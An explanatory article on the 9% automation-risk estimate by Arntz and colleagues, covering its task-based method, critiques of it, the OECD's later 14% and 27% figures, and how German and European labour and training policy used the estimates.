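# The influence of Melanie Arntz's 9% automation estimate on policy and public debate

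## How the 9% estimate was made and what it measures

In their 2016 paper *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 OECD countries were at high risk of automation. The employment directorate of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, commissioned the study and published it as a working paper. All three economists worked at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and Arntz was also a junior professor at the University of Heidelberg.

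Arntz and her co-authors were responding to a much higher estimate. Three years earlier, two Oxford researchers had put 47% of US employment in the high-risk group, and others had used the Oxford results to reach 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany. Arntz's team found 9% for the United States. If machines could soon do nearly half of all jobs, governments would have reason to prepare for technological unemployment, the lasting unemployment that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. If the share is closer to 9%, retraining a smaller group of workers seems more urgent.

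### The Frey and Osborne estimate

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne started with a workshop of machine-learning researchers at Oxford. The researchers read occupation descriptions from a US government database and judged, yes or no, whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks of each job, given enough data. Frey and Osborne kept the 70 occupations the researchers felt most confident about. Of these, 37 were labelled "at risk", according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

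Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 632 more occupations, based on nine attributes of each, including manual dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness. They chose such attributes because they thought machines would not soon overcome three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling things in unstructured surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. The model learned from the 70 labelled occupations which attributes went with a "yes", and gave every occupation an automatability score between 0 and 100%. Frey and Osborne counted scores above 70% as high risk. Those occupations accounted for 47% of US employment. They set no fixed period for the automation of these jobs, but described it as "maybe a decade or two".

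Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) point out in *Digitalization and the Future of Work* that, strictly speaking, the score estimates the probability that the workshop experts would have called the occupation automatable. Bookkeeping clerks scored 98%, so according to the model, the experts would almost certainly have called bookkeeping automatable. The score does not mean that machines could do 98% of a bookkeeper's tasks, or that a bookkeeper had a 98% chance of losing the job.

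### From occupations to individual workers

Frey and Osborne took an occupation-based approach, giving every worker in an occupation the same risk of automation. Arntz and colleagues thought this overstated the risk. They cited the economists David Autor and Michael Handel, who had found large differences in tasks among people in the same occupation, and Alexandra Spitz-Oener, who had found that most of the adjustment to earlier computerisation took place within occupations, as workers' tasks changed. Arntz and colleagues therefore took a task-based approach, estimating the risk from the tasks that individual workers report.

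Arntz and colleagues used data from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks workers how often they do things such as give presentations, sell, solve complex problems and work physically for long periods. They turned the answers into rough shares of working time. They started with the US part of the survey, where they could match each worker to the Frey and Osborne scores.

The match was not clean. The survey data gave each worker's occupation only as a two-digit code, a broad group that takes in several of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations, often with very different scores. Arntz and colleagues therefore copied each worker once for every score that might apply, and gave the copies equal weights adding up to one. They then ran a regression of the scores on the workers' characteristics:

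$$y_{ij} = \sum_{n} \beta_n x_{in} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is candidate score $j$ for worker $i$, the $x_{in}$ are that worker's tasks and other characteristics, and the coefficients $\beta_n$ measure how strongly each characteristic goes with a higher or lower score. A transformation keeps all predictions between 0 and 100%. The fitted model yields one predicted score per worker, $\hat{y}_i$, and this prediction helps to pick among the candidates. The new weight of each copy is

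$$w_{ij} = \frac{f(\hat{y}_i - y_{ij})}{\sum_{k} f(\hat{y}_i - y_{ik})}$$

where $f$ is the bell-shaped normal curve, so that candidates close to the prediction gain weight and distant ones lose it. Take an invented clerk whose two-digit group covers occupations scored 96, 90 and 40. If the regression predicts 55 for a person with her tasks, the copy scored 40 lies nearest and counts for more in the next round. Arntz and colleagues repeated the regression and the reweighting until the weights settled.

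The model used 25 task shares. Scores were lower for workers who spent more time presenting, influencing people, programming or reading professional publications, and higher for those who spent more time selling, exchanging information or using their fingers and hands. The model also included non-task variables, such as the worker's sex, age, education, income, test results and firm size. Critics later objected to the use of these variables.

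Arntz and colleagues applied the US coefficients to workers in the other 20 countries to estimate figures there. This drops the assumption that a German machine operator does the same tasks as an American one, but still assumes that workers with the same tasks and characteristics have equally automatable jobs in every country.

### The results and the 70% line

In the United States, 9% of workers had an automatability of at least 70%. The share was 12% in Germany, Austria and Spain and 6% in Korea and Estonia, and it averaged 9% across all 21 countries. Risk fell steeply with schooling. Among American workers, 44% of those with lower secondary education were at high risk, compared with 19% of those who had finished upper secondary school and at most 1% of university graduates.

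Austria's share of jobs at high risk of automation was about three percentage points above the American one because Austria had a smaller proportion of highly educated workers, even though Austrians did less automatable work than Americans with the same education. Arntz and colleagues also found lower shares in countries that invested heavily in information technology. They suggested that some of these countries had already automated the easy tasks, in which case a high share partly reflects automation that has not happened yet.

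Arntz and colleagues said their 9% estimate was far below Frey and Osborne's 47% because people in occupations considered at high risk of automation spend part of their day on things machines do badly, especially dealing with other people. They gave two examples, using a separate US survey with detailed occupation codes. Frey and Osborne put the automatability of bookkeeping clerks at 98%, but only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespersons had an automatability of 92%, but only 4% of them worked without either.

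The retail example is weaker than it looks. Nearly all shop assistants talk to customers, but that doesn't show that shops need them to, since customers can also serve themselves. And in the regression, time spent selling raises a worker's score. The two examples illustrate how tasks vary within an occupation, but the 9% estimate comes from the whole model.

The estimate also depends a good deal on where the threshold for high risk is set. In an invented workforce of ten people, five score 95 and five score 5, so half are at high risk. If a closer look at their tasks changes the scores to 75, 65, 65, 60, 60, 40, 40, 35, 35 and 25, the average is still 50, but only one person is above the threshold.

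The real data followed a similar pattern, with occupation-based scores bunched at the two ends of the scale and task-based scores closer to the middle. The median US worker in the 2016 study had an automatability of 35%, so the result doesn't mean that 9% of jobs can be automated and 91% are safe. The estimate also depends on the threshold and on what is counted. *From Occupations to Tasks* (2025) counts occupations instead of workers, sets the threshold at 50% on a score of its own, and arrives at about 25% of 974 US occupations.

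### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

Arntz and colleagues insisted that even the 9% was not a forecast of job losses, partly because firms adopt new technology slowly. In a 2015 ZEW survey, only 18% of German firms had heard of "Industrie 4.0", the government's programme for connecting and digitalising industry, and 4% had started such a project or were about to. A machine also has to be cheaper than the worker it would replace, and wages can fall in response. There are legal obstacles too, such as liability for accidents involving driverless cars, and many people may still prefer a human nurse.

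Workers can also keep their jobs by changing what they do. When a machine takes over part of a job, the worker may spend the freed time supervising the machine or doing tasks it cannot handle. Past computerisation mostly had this effect.

The remaining reason is new demand for labour. People have to build and maintain the machines. Firms with lower costs can cut prices and sell more, and workers whose productivity rises may earn more and spend it. Arntz and colleagues cited a study by Gregory, Zierahn and Anna Salomons, which estimated that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. That study covered an earlier wave of technology, and in their 2016 paper Arntz and colleagues were more worried about the people affected by the next one. They expected low-skilled workers to bear most of the burden of adjustment and doubted that retraining would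 easily restore these workers' advantage over machines.

The two camps agree that exposure to automation is not the same as job loss. Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that their 47% estimate "wasn't even a prediction" and covered only what was technically possible.

Like Frey and Osborne's estimate, the 9% figure depends on judgements that a group of experts made about 70 occupations in 2013. Arntz and colleagues collected no new evidence about what machines can do. Their regression is fitted to the Frey and Osborne scores, which are based on those judgements. A worker who spends much of the week programming gets a low score because occupations with a lot of programming got low scores in Frey and Osborne's data. Any mistake the experts made about a kind of work therefore also affects the 9% figure.

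Arntz and colleagues suspected that the experts had overestimated what machines could do. *More than programming?* (2023) offers some support for this. It describes a later survey of 300 specialists in AI and robotics, who judged around 20% fewer of the same 70 occupations to be at risk. But both surveys collected opinions, and progress in AI can make both outdated.

### Objections to the model

Researchers have largely accepted the case for looking at tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes a practical consensus that occupation-level labels are too coarse, though it treats the dispute between 47% and 9% as unresolved. Critics have instead attacked the way Arntz and colleagues derived a percentage from task data.

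The most damaging criticism came from Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth in PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017). They found it surprising that two studies using the same occupation scores had reached such different estimates. They rebuilt the 2016 study's dataset, reproduced its results for the United States, and then replaced its model with their own. Using the same survey and the same 70% threshold, they found shares of jobs at high risk of automation that were roughly three to four times as large.

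| Share of jobs at high risk | Arntz and colleagues | PwC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 38% |
| Germany | 12% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 10% | 30% |
| Japan | 7% | 21% |

PwC agreed that accounting for tasks lowers the risk somewhat, but called the very low share "an artefact of their predictive model". To show this, Berriman and Hawksworth ran the 2016 procedure with three sets of explanatory variables. As the model got better at predicting, the scores spread from the middle towards both ends, and more workers scored above 70%.

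The logic is sound but limited. A regression that explains its target poorly predicts a score near the average for most people, so few of them reach 70%, whatever their tasks. But a model that is "better at predicting" here is better at matching the Frey and Osborne score, which is the same for everyone in an occupation. A model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce the occupation-based result, and any real difference between two bookkeepers would count as an error. PwC's exercise shows that the 9% is sensitive to the choice of model, but it cannot show which share is closer to the truth. PwC published neither the variables in the three sets nor figures for how well each performed.

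In a short journal article, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) examined whether tasks or method explain the gap between 47% and 9%. They kept their model and changed only the description of the workers. When they gave every worker the median tasks of his or her occupation, 38% of US jobs came out at high risk. (The match with PwC's 38% is a coincidence.) When they put back the tasks that each person had reported, the share dropped to 9%. On this evidence, data and method account for the step from 47% to 38%, and differences between workers in the same occupation account for the rest.

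Arntz and colleagues attributed the drop to specialisation. Among three clerks, one might train newcomers, another give presentations and the third plan the others' work. Each does a task that is hard to automate, but the median time spent on each of these tasks is zero because two of the three clerks never do it. The median clerk therefore looks easy to automate.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. The median clerk is a composite who may not match any real clerk, and a composite built from averages would do a little of each task that is hard to automate. Using the median may therefore explain some of the 29-point drop.

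In an independent test, the choice of model had a bigger effect. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, asked 35 Austrian experts which common occupations would have their characteristic tasks substituted to a significant degree within ten years. They linked the answers to PIAAC and compared two kinds of model. The first, which resembled Frey and Osborne's, was trained on yes-or-no labels for only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed. It put 45% of Austrian workers at high risk. The second, which resembled the 2016 model, was trained on the percentage of experts who had said yes, and it put 12% at high risk. Both models used individual workers' tasks, so ignoring those tasks cannot explain the 33-point difference. When Lorenz and colleagues used occupation medians in the second model instead, the share rose from 12%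 to 20%, a much smaller effect than Arntz and colleagues had found in the US data.

Part of the difference comes from how the labels record experts' uncertainty. A model trained on yes-or-no labels for clear-cut occupations produces scores clustered near 0 and 100. Percentages preserve the experts' disagreement, so the scores stay nearer the middle. Frey and Osborne also kept only the occupations their experts felt sure about, which may partly explain their 47%. Lorenz and colleagues considered the lower shares more plausible because the model trained on percentages did better on data it had not seen. Yes-or-no labels do not always produce a large share, however. A later OECD study, best known for its 14% average, used the 70 original labels and individual tasks, and found 10% for the United States.

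Osborne and Frey also argued that the 2016 model was hardly task-based, because it used workers' sex, age, education and income. By its logic, they wrote, a female taxi driver with a doctorate is safer from the self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The model does rate women as safer, but only trivially, since the coefficient for sex is close to zero. Education and income matter more, as both lower the predicted score even when two workers report the same tasks. It is hard to see why a driver's degree would affect whether a machine can do the driving. One defense of including them is that a degree may stand in for differences in work that the survey misses. Even then, the finding that risk is concentrated among less educated workers is partly built into the model and cannot count as an independent discovery.

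Osborne and Frey also doubted that tasks vary much within an occupation. They had acknowledged in 2013 that their method ignored such variation, but they thought it was minor because a cashier's job, for example, is much the same everywhere. The survey evidence goes against this view, at least for office work, as the case of the bookkeepers shows. Their better argument was that firms reorganise work to suit new machines. Farm labourers' tasks in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. A firm that automates bookkeeping could likewise assign the remaining client conversations to a few employees and cut the other posts. The 2016 paper assumes that people whose routine tasks disappear will mostly fill the time with other work in the same job. The PIAAC data can't show which will happen, because they record only what workers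 did at the time of the survey.

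## How the OECD used the estimate and later replaced it

The OECD paid for the 2016 study by Arntz and colleagues but did not adopt its results as an official view. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's director for employment, labour and social affairs, authorised its release as a working paper, a format the OECD uses for "preliminary results or research in progress". A notice at the front tells readers not to report working papers as the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

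In May 2016, the month the paper first appeared, the OECD also used the estimate in a policy brief published under its own name, *Automation and Independent Work in a Digital Economy*, so journalists who later credited the 9% to the OECD had some reason to do so.

### The policy brief of May 2016

In the brief, the OECD called analysing tasks "a better approach" than scoring whole occupations. It reported that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation and that another 25% faced major change, because their automatability lay between 50% and 70%. It concluded that mass technological unemployment "can be discounted", but warned that less educated workers faced the greatest risk.

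That conclusion is firmer than the paper's. Arntz and colleagues wrote that automation was "unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs", but they did not base this on the 9% estimate alone. Losing 9% of all jobs without replacing them would cause mass unemployment. They also argued that firms adopt machines slowly, workers change tasks and new technology creates work elsewhere, and their conclusion depends on those arguments.

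The OECD also misdescribed the 70% threshold in its brief, defining a high-risk job as one in which machines could do at least 70% of the tasks. In the paper, 70% is a predicted score, not a share of tasks. If someone had measured that machines could do 70% of a job's tasks, an employer could identify the remaining 30% and redesign the job around them, but the predicted score doesn't break a job down by task.

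This mistake was easy to make because Arntz and her co-authors explained that jobs with larger shares of automatable tasks are more exposed, which sounds like a count of tasks. In their summary, they also shortened the result to "9% of jobs are automatable", leaving out the threshold.

### The Employment Outlooks of 2016 and 2017

The OECD Employment Outlook, an annual report on labour markets in the member countries, is more authoritative than a working paper because the OECD publishes it under the responsibility of its Secretary-General. The 9% estimate did not feature prominently in the next two editions.

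The 2016 edition still focused on the aftermath of the financial crisis (OECD, 2016). Its chapters covered vulnerable young people, job quality, the use of skills at work, structural reforms and gender gaps in emerging economies. Scarpetta's editorial dealt with missing jobs and stagnant wages. He mentioned digitalisation only near the end, as a challenge for a future jobs strategy, and did not cite the estimate he had authorised for publication that spring.

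The 2017 edition discussed technology more, but focused on the effects it had already had (OECD, 2017). Scarpetta's editorial, which again did not mention the 9% estimate, described a hollowing out of the middle of the labour market. Between 1995 and 2015, middle-skill jobs' share of total employment fell by 7.6 percentage points, while the high-skill share rose by 5.3 points and the low-skill share by 2.3. He judged that technology had almost certainly played a major role and that the effect of international supply chains was probably small.

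The evidence came from the edition's third chapter. Falco, MacDonald and Salvatori (2017) presented its results at a conference in Warsaw in *How Technology and Globalisation Are Transforming the Labour Market*. They compared industries across countries between 1995 and 2007. Where the use of information technology rose by 10%, high-skill employment in manufacturing rose by about 1.5% relative to middle-skill employment, and total manufacturing employment fell by about 0.5%. They found no negative effect on employment across the whole economy.

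Falco and colleagues did not need the 9% estimate and did not mention it in their presentation. They measured how employment had changed as firms adopted technology, whereas Arntz and colleagues estimated what machines might be able to do. Falco and colleagues' results support the view that technology changes the mix of jobs more than the total number, but the results are correlations from a period before modern machine learning.

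### From 9% to 14%

In the OECD working paper *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini produced a new estimate that put 14% of jobs at high risk of automation and another 32% at a risk of between 50% and 70%. The OECD (2018) based a policy brief on the new study and still listed the 2016 paper among the brief's references.

The OECD completed its move away from the 9% estimate in the 2019 Employment Outlook. The second chapter of that edition, *The future of work* (2019), cites both Arntz and colleagues and Nedelkoska and Quintini for the method of analysing the tasks in individual jobs, but it uses the 14% and 32% figures instead of the 9%.

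Nedelkoska and Quintini differed from Arntz and colleagues in three main ways:

- **Countries.** They covered 32 countries instead of 21. The survey had since added places such as Greece and Slovenia, where the share at high risk was well above average.
- **Occupational detail.** Arntz and colleagues had only broad occupation codes for American workers. Nedelkoska and Quintini used the Canadian part of PIAAC, which had a large sample and detailed codes. They could pick out workers in the 70 occupations that the Oxford experts had labelled.
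- **Model.** They fitted a model directly to the experts' yes-or-no labels, instead of to the scores that Frey and Osborne had derived from them. As explanations they used only tasks related to the three engineering bottlenecks, such as working with the fingers, solving complex problems, teaching and negotiating. Sex, age, education and income dropped out.

The new model addressed two objections to the 2016 model: its matching was cleaner, and having a degree no longer lowered a taxi driver's risk score. But PIAAC has no question about caring for people, so the new model may exaggerate the risk for nurses and care workers.

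The additional countries cannot account for the whole increase, because the share also rose in countries that both studies covered. It rose only from 9% to 10% in the United States, but from 12% to 18% in Germany. Arntz and colleagues found no country above 12%, whereas Nedelkoska and Quintini put Slovakia, which was also in both studies, at 34%. The new method evidently changed the ranking of countries as well as the average, which is a reason for caution about any single country's figure.

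Both studies rely on the same expert judgements from 2013, so none of the increase reflects progress in technology, and it does not show that the risk grew by half in two years. The middle band, jobs facing major change, also changed. Together with high-risk jobs, it made up 34% of jobs in the 2016 brief and 46% in the 2019 Outlook.

### How the OECD described the 14%

The OECD used the new figure to make much the same argument as before. It wrote in the 2019 chapter that "only 14%" of jobs were at risk of complete automation, "rather than close to 50%" as other research had suggested, and that a substantial fall in employment was unlikely. It again objected that workers in the same occupation do different tasks. It also warned that the estimate left out any jobs that technology might create.

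The chapter's other caveats resemble those of the 2016 paper and concern labour costs, regulation and customers' preferences. In a European opinion survey, most people were happy to see robots in factories and space exploration but much more negative about them in health care and education. The OECD did not necessarily take these caveats from Arntz and colleagues. For its account of how technology creates jobs, the chapter cites other economists, including David Autor, Anna Salomons, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

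The most visible statement of the estimate, in the highlights of the 2019 edition (OECD, 2019), left out the caveats. Secretary-General Angel Gurría, in the foreword, and Scarpetta, in the editorial, both wrote that automation could make 14% of jobs "disappear" within 15 to 20 years. An infographic a few pages later more accurately describes these jobs as "at high risk". Another OECD report, on digital transformation, gives a period of 10 to 20 years for the same 14%.

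The model does not produce any such period, and the "decade or two" was only Frey and Osborne's rough guess. "Disappear" also suggests job losses, and Arntz and colleagues had warned against reading their estimate that way. "Could" allows for other outcomes, but a minister who read only the editorial would probably take the 14% as a forecast.

The case for the OECD's policy advice would be much the same at 9% or 14%, because it depends on which workers are at risk. Gurría and Scarpetta both pointed out that low-skilled adults were 40 percentage points less likely than high-skilled adults to take part in training, even though their jobs were at greater risk of automation. They called for better adult learning and for social protection that also covers people outside standard jobs.

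### The 27% and the return to occupations

In its 2023 Employment Outlook, an edition about AI, the OECD reported a figure of about 27%. According to the OECD's *Using AI in the workplace*, this is the share of employment in the occupations at highest risk of automation, taking AI into account. The 2016 estimate of 9% measured something else, so the higher figure doesn't show that the risk tripled. Because the new figure classifies jobs by occupation, it puts a bookkeeper who spends the day advising clients in the same group as a colleague who only enters invoices.

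Julie Lassébie and Glenda Quintini had developed the measure in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate and what does it mean for workers?* (2022). They asked AI experts how far machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities, then used a US database to see which occupations need them. This gave the OECD new judgements about technology, which the 9% and 14% estimates lacked. The experts thought that several abilities Frey and Osborne had treated as bottlenecks could now be automated.

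The drawback was a return to the occupation-based approach that the OECD had criticised in 2016. The new approach rates each skill within an occupation separately, but it does not capture differences between people in the same occupation. Lassébie and Quintini found that only 18 to 27% of the skills and abilities needed in the "highest risk" occupations were highly automatable, so the label does not mean that machines could take over most of the job.

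| OECD figure | What it counts | Expert judgements | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (2016) | Workers with a predicted score of at least 70% | Oxford workshop, 2013 | 21 countries |
| 14% (2018) | Workers with a predicted score of at least 70%, from a new model | Oxford workshop, 2013 | 32 countries |
| 27% (2023) | All workers in the occupations at highest risk | New survey of AI experts | OECD average |

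These three numbers reflect differences in countries, models and definitions as well as changes in technology, so comparing them does not show how much AI has raised the risk. To measure that, the OECD would have to apply the same method to old and new expert judgements and keep the workforce fixed.

The 27% is now the OECD figure that politicians quote. Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, quotes it in a draft resolution that a committee adopted in September 2026. Karamanli adds in the next sentence that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both statements can be true, since AI can affect much of an occupation's work without making its workers replaceable.

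### What happened to the jobs at risk

In the 2021 OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez compared the risk scores from the OECD's 2018 study with changes in employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Total employment grew in every country, and it grew faster in those where the risk had been higher at the start.

From 2012 to 2019, employment rose by 6% in occupations at high risk of automation and by 18% in those at low risk. High-risk occupations employed more people than before but made up a smaller share of the economy.

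Less educated workers became more concentrated in high-risk occupations over these years. Their employment rate still kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their number fell as older workers retired and younger ones stayed in school longer.

The comparison partly supports the scores' ranking of occupations, since those rated as risky did grow more slowly. But automation may not be the cause, because offshoring and the long decline of manufacturing affect many of the same jobs. The totals also look better because many countries were still recovering from the financial crisis during this period. The OECD had calculated that at the end of 2015 its member countries were still 5.6 million jobs short of their pre-crisis employment rate.

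Nor can these results decide between 9%, 14% and 47%, since none of the models behind them predicts job losses by a given date.

### AI and employment in 2026

The 2025 Employment Outlook was mainly about ageing populations and a coming shortage of workers. A year later the OECD examined whether AI had begun to take jobs, using data on hiring and unemployment instead of risk scores. The OECD (2026) reported a record 670 million people in work in May 2026, about 26% more than in 2001, and an unemployment rate of 4.9%. It expected employment to grow by 0.3% in 2026 and 0.6% in 2027.

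*From resilience to risk*, the first chapter of the OECD's 2026 Outlook, examined whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were the reason young people were doing less well in the labour market. It used LinkedIn data on the hiring of AI specialists to estimate when firms had started to use the models intensively, which was between mid-2023 and early 2024, depending on the country. It then looked for a sudden change in the labour market at that time.

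They found little sign of an effect from language models. Unemployment among recent graduates had been rising relative to the rest of the population since before the pandemic, and that trend did not change when firms adopted language models. Among young people without a degree, the gap began to widen in the United States in early 2024, but it narrowed in Australia from the middle of that year and stayed flat in Canada and the euro area. The trend in job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to language models, relative to the least exposed, did not change at the end of 2023 either. The same was true of advertisements for junior posts in the United States.

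The OECD concluded that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", and called the finding preliminary. Some researchers find no significant effect of generative AI on employment, while others find that it harms the prospects of people early in their careers. The OECD suspects that the business cycle caused some of the reported harm, because many exposed occupations are in finance, information and professional services, where firms cut hiring quickly when borrowing is expensive or the outlook is uncertain.

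The warning is fair, but the OECD's own test is imprecise. If firms need several years to reorganise work around AI, employment may fall gradually, with no visible break. The hiring of AI specialists is also an imperfect guide to how much everyone else uses the technology. The OECD acknowledges that economy-wide averages can hide job losses in particular occupations.

The OECD's 2026 surveys on AI at work, which covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, provide more direct evidence. The results in its December 2026 brief, *The employment impact of AI*, do not point to widespread job displacement. Few firms said that AI had played a major role in reducing their headcount. According to *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a report on the findings in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 39% of employers using AI had added staff over the previous year and 11% had cut staff. More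 than 70% of employers expected no cuts.

These percentages do not show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to buy new technology. Firms that use AI need to be compared with similar firms that do not. The OECD also found a larger risk for low-skilled workers, people early in their careers and employees of large firms. Arntz and colleagues had expected low-skilled workers to bear most of the burden, but their model did not measure the risk to beginners. Beginners' first tasks may be the easiest to automate, and employers can cut their jobs by not hiring.

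## Use in German and European policy discussion

The German labour ministry had the task-based estimate a year before the OECD published it. In *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, a short report that the ministry commissioned from ZEW, Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) estimated that 12% of German jobs and 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The relevant number for German readers was therefore 12%. Arntz was not an author, though she had co-written a report on technological change for the same ministry in 2014. Gregory and Zierahn later wrote the OECD paper with her.

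### Applying the Oxford scores to Germany

The bank ING-DiBa soon published a much larger estimate in *Die Roboter kommen* ("The robots are coming"). The economists Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk matched Frey and Osborne's scores to 369 German occupations, which covered 81% of employees. They concluded that technology threatened 18.3 million jobs in their present form, or 59% of the jobs they examined. Office workers and unskilled labourers faced the highest risk, at about 85%, and managers the lowest, at 11%.

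Brzeski and Burk's 59% is an average score across German workers, so it is not equivalent to Frey and Osborne's 47%, which counts only workers in occupations scoring above 70%. Brzeski and Burk multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by its score. Germany had 630,000 insurance clerks with a score of 66%, so they counted about 420,000 of those jobs as threatened. Under Frey and Osborne's rule, none of them would count.

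Bonin and colleagues kept the 70% threshold for high automation risk. They found that 42% of jobs in Germany exceeded it under the occupation-based approach, compared with 12% under the task-based approach. Comparing the bank's average with ZEW's 12%, which counts only jobs above the threshold, therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

Bonin and colleagues dated the ZEW report 14 April 2015, and the bank's study did not appear until 30 April, so the report was not a reply to it. The bank's economists were less pessimistic than their title suggested. They expected a gradual shift and many new jobs, especially in IT, but thought it unrealistic to assume that displaced workers could simply move into other fields.

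Bonin and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their model. It could match workers to the right Oxford score only if high-risk and low-risk occupations involved clearly different tasks, and in the survey data they often did not. They treated this overlap as a central finding, since it meant that many people in supposedly high-risk occupations do much the same work as people in low-risk ones. But the overlap is also consistent with PwC's later objection that the low share came from a model that predicted the Oxford scores poorly.

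### Three similar German figures

Other German studies seemed to confirm the low share. Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, assessed whether computers could already do each of some 8,000 tasks listed for about 4,000 occupations in a German database. They found that about 15% of employees worked in occupations with a high potential for automation.

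The 15% figure is useful because it does not depend on the Oxford workshop's judgements. It also complicates ZEW's argument, because Dengler and Matthes gave everyone in an occupation the same rating and still got a figure well below 50%. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2020), in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, suggested a reason: the German database is detailed enough to capture the relevant differences between jobs. People may also give more cautious answers when they judge individual tasks than when they judge a whole occupation. In addition, the IAB study covered the technology of its day, whereas Frey and Osborne were looking a decade or two ahead.

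*Herausforderungen der Digitalisierung für die Zukunft der Arbeitswelt*, a ZEW policy brief by Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2016), reported a survey for the labour ministry and the IAB in which 13% of German employees expected machines to do their work within ten years. Only a third of that group worried about losing their job.

| German figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | ING-DiBa | Average Oxford score of the jobs examined |
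| 42% | Bonin and colleagues | Workers in occupations scoring above 70% |
| 12% | Bonin and colleagues | Workers whose own predicted score is above 70% |
| 15% | Dengler and Matthes | Employees in occupations that computers could already largely take over |
| 13% | Survey for the ministry and the IAB | Employees who expect a machine to do their work within ten years |

In 2020, Arntz and colleagues cited the 13% and 15% figures as evidence that the true automation potential was closer to 10% than 50%. Both figures are consistent with that conclusion, but one is based on employees' expectations and the other on a count of automatable tasks, and neither can validate a model's 70% threshold.

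### The White Paper "Work 4.0"

The German labour ministry (BMAS) published its *White Paper Work 4.0* in 2016, after a long public consultation on the future of work. The ministry quoted the estimates of 47% for the United States and 42% for Germany, but objected that both assumed firms would automate everything they could, including every task in an occupation. Allowing for differences in tasks, it wrote, about 12% of German employees had jobs at high risk of automation. It credited this figure to Bonin and colleagues and mentioned the OECD paper in a footnote as a source for other countries. The passage does not include the 9% estimate.

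The ministry called the 12% a technical potential and acknowledged that its closeness to the 13% and 15% might be a coincidence. It used the three figures only as a rough estimate, between a seventh and an eighth of employees, which it considered significant but far below 47%. However, it misreported the survey, writing that 13% of employees were afraid a machine would take their job, when 13% was the share who expected it. According to ZEW, only about 4% of all employees both expected it and were worried.

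The ministry relied on employment forecasts to judge whether Germany would have enough work. In the forecast it had commissioned, employment in 2030 would be about the same as in 2014 if digitalisation continued slowly. With faster digitalisation, 27 industries would lose an additional 750,000 jobs and 13 others would gain a million, a net gain of about 250,000. Such forecasts suited the ministry's question better because they include new jobs, which the 12% figure leaves out, but they depend on assumptions about growth and policy that may not hold.

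The ministry still proposed intervening in the labour market. It wanted to gradually turn unemployment insurance into an "employment insurance" that would support people before they lost their jobs. Everyone would have a right to independent advice on careers and training, and later perhaps a right to training itself. Workers without a vocational qualification would get more help to obtain one. The ministry also wanted a national conference on training with the federal government, the states, employers and unions.

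When the ministry called for better qualifications to keep the middle class from shrinking, it cited the ZEW studies (Bonin and colleagues and the 2016 OECD paper) alongside its own forecast. It also used these studies to reject the prospect of mass unemployment.

Bonin and colleagues saw no great danger of job losses as long as workers kept adapting, but expected some groups to find this much harder than others. Average automatability was 80% for Germans with only primary education and 18% for those with a doctorate. It was 61% for the lowest-paid tenth of employees and 20% for the highest-paid tenth. The researchers recommended training for low-skilled workers, who benefited from it but took part less often, and left open which programmes would work best.

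### Training policy after 2016

Germany expanded its support for training, but the case for doing so long predated the ZEW estimate. The ministry traced preventive labour-market policy to a debate about automation in the 1960s, which led to an employment promotion law in 1969. Germany had already improved access to training for low-skilled workers in 2016, before the White Paper, partly because PIAAC had shown that many of them lacked basic skills. Arntz and colleagues used the same survey, but this finding was about people's skills, not how automatable their jobs were. Employers wanted skilled staff for an ageing economy and unions wanted paid time for learning, but they disagreed about who should pay.

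In 2018 Germany passed the Qualifizierungschancengesetz, a law on training opportunities that allowed the state to support training for people still in work. Later laws extended this support in 2020 and 2024, according to a guide for employers from Bitkom (2026), the association of the German digital industry. The aim is to help firms and employees adapt to technological change and digitalisation, which would make sense whether 12% or 42% of jobs were at risk of automation. Researchers at two government institutes were also projecting that by 2035 about 3.2 million new jobs would appear in Germany and 3.8 million would disappear, which supported the case for retraining without relying on any automation score.

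The next major document was the national skills strategy, *Nationale Weiterbildungsstrategie* (2019), from the labour and education ministries (BMAS and BMBF). It cited newer OECD research, a 2018 study by Nedelkoska and Quintini that had put the German share at 18%. It also cited an IAB study on how much of the money spent on training flows back to the public purse. That return is probably a better argument for a finance minister than any estimate of automation risk.

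By 2023, the government's reasons for supporting training had broadened further. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Aus- und Weiterbildungsförderung* (2023), a bill to strengthen support for training, first cited climate neutrality and digitalisation, then the energy crisis, broken supply chains, and job cuts in some regions alongside labour shortages in others. A car worker whose factory stops making combustion engines needs retraining even if no machine can do the old job.

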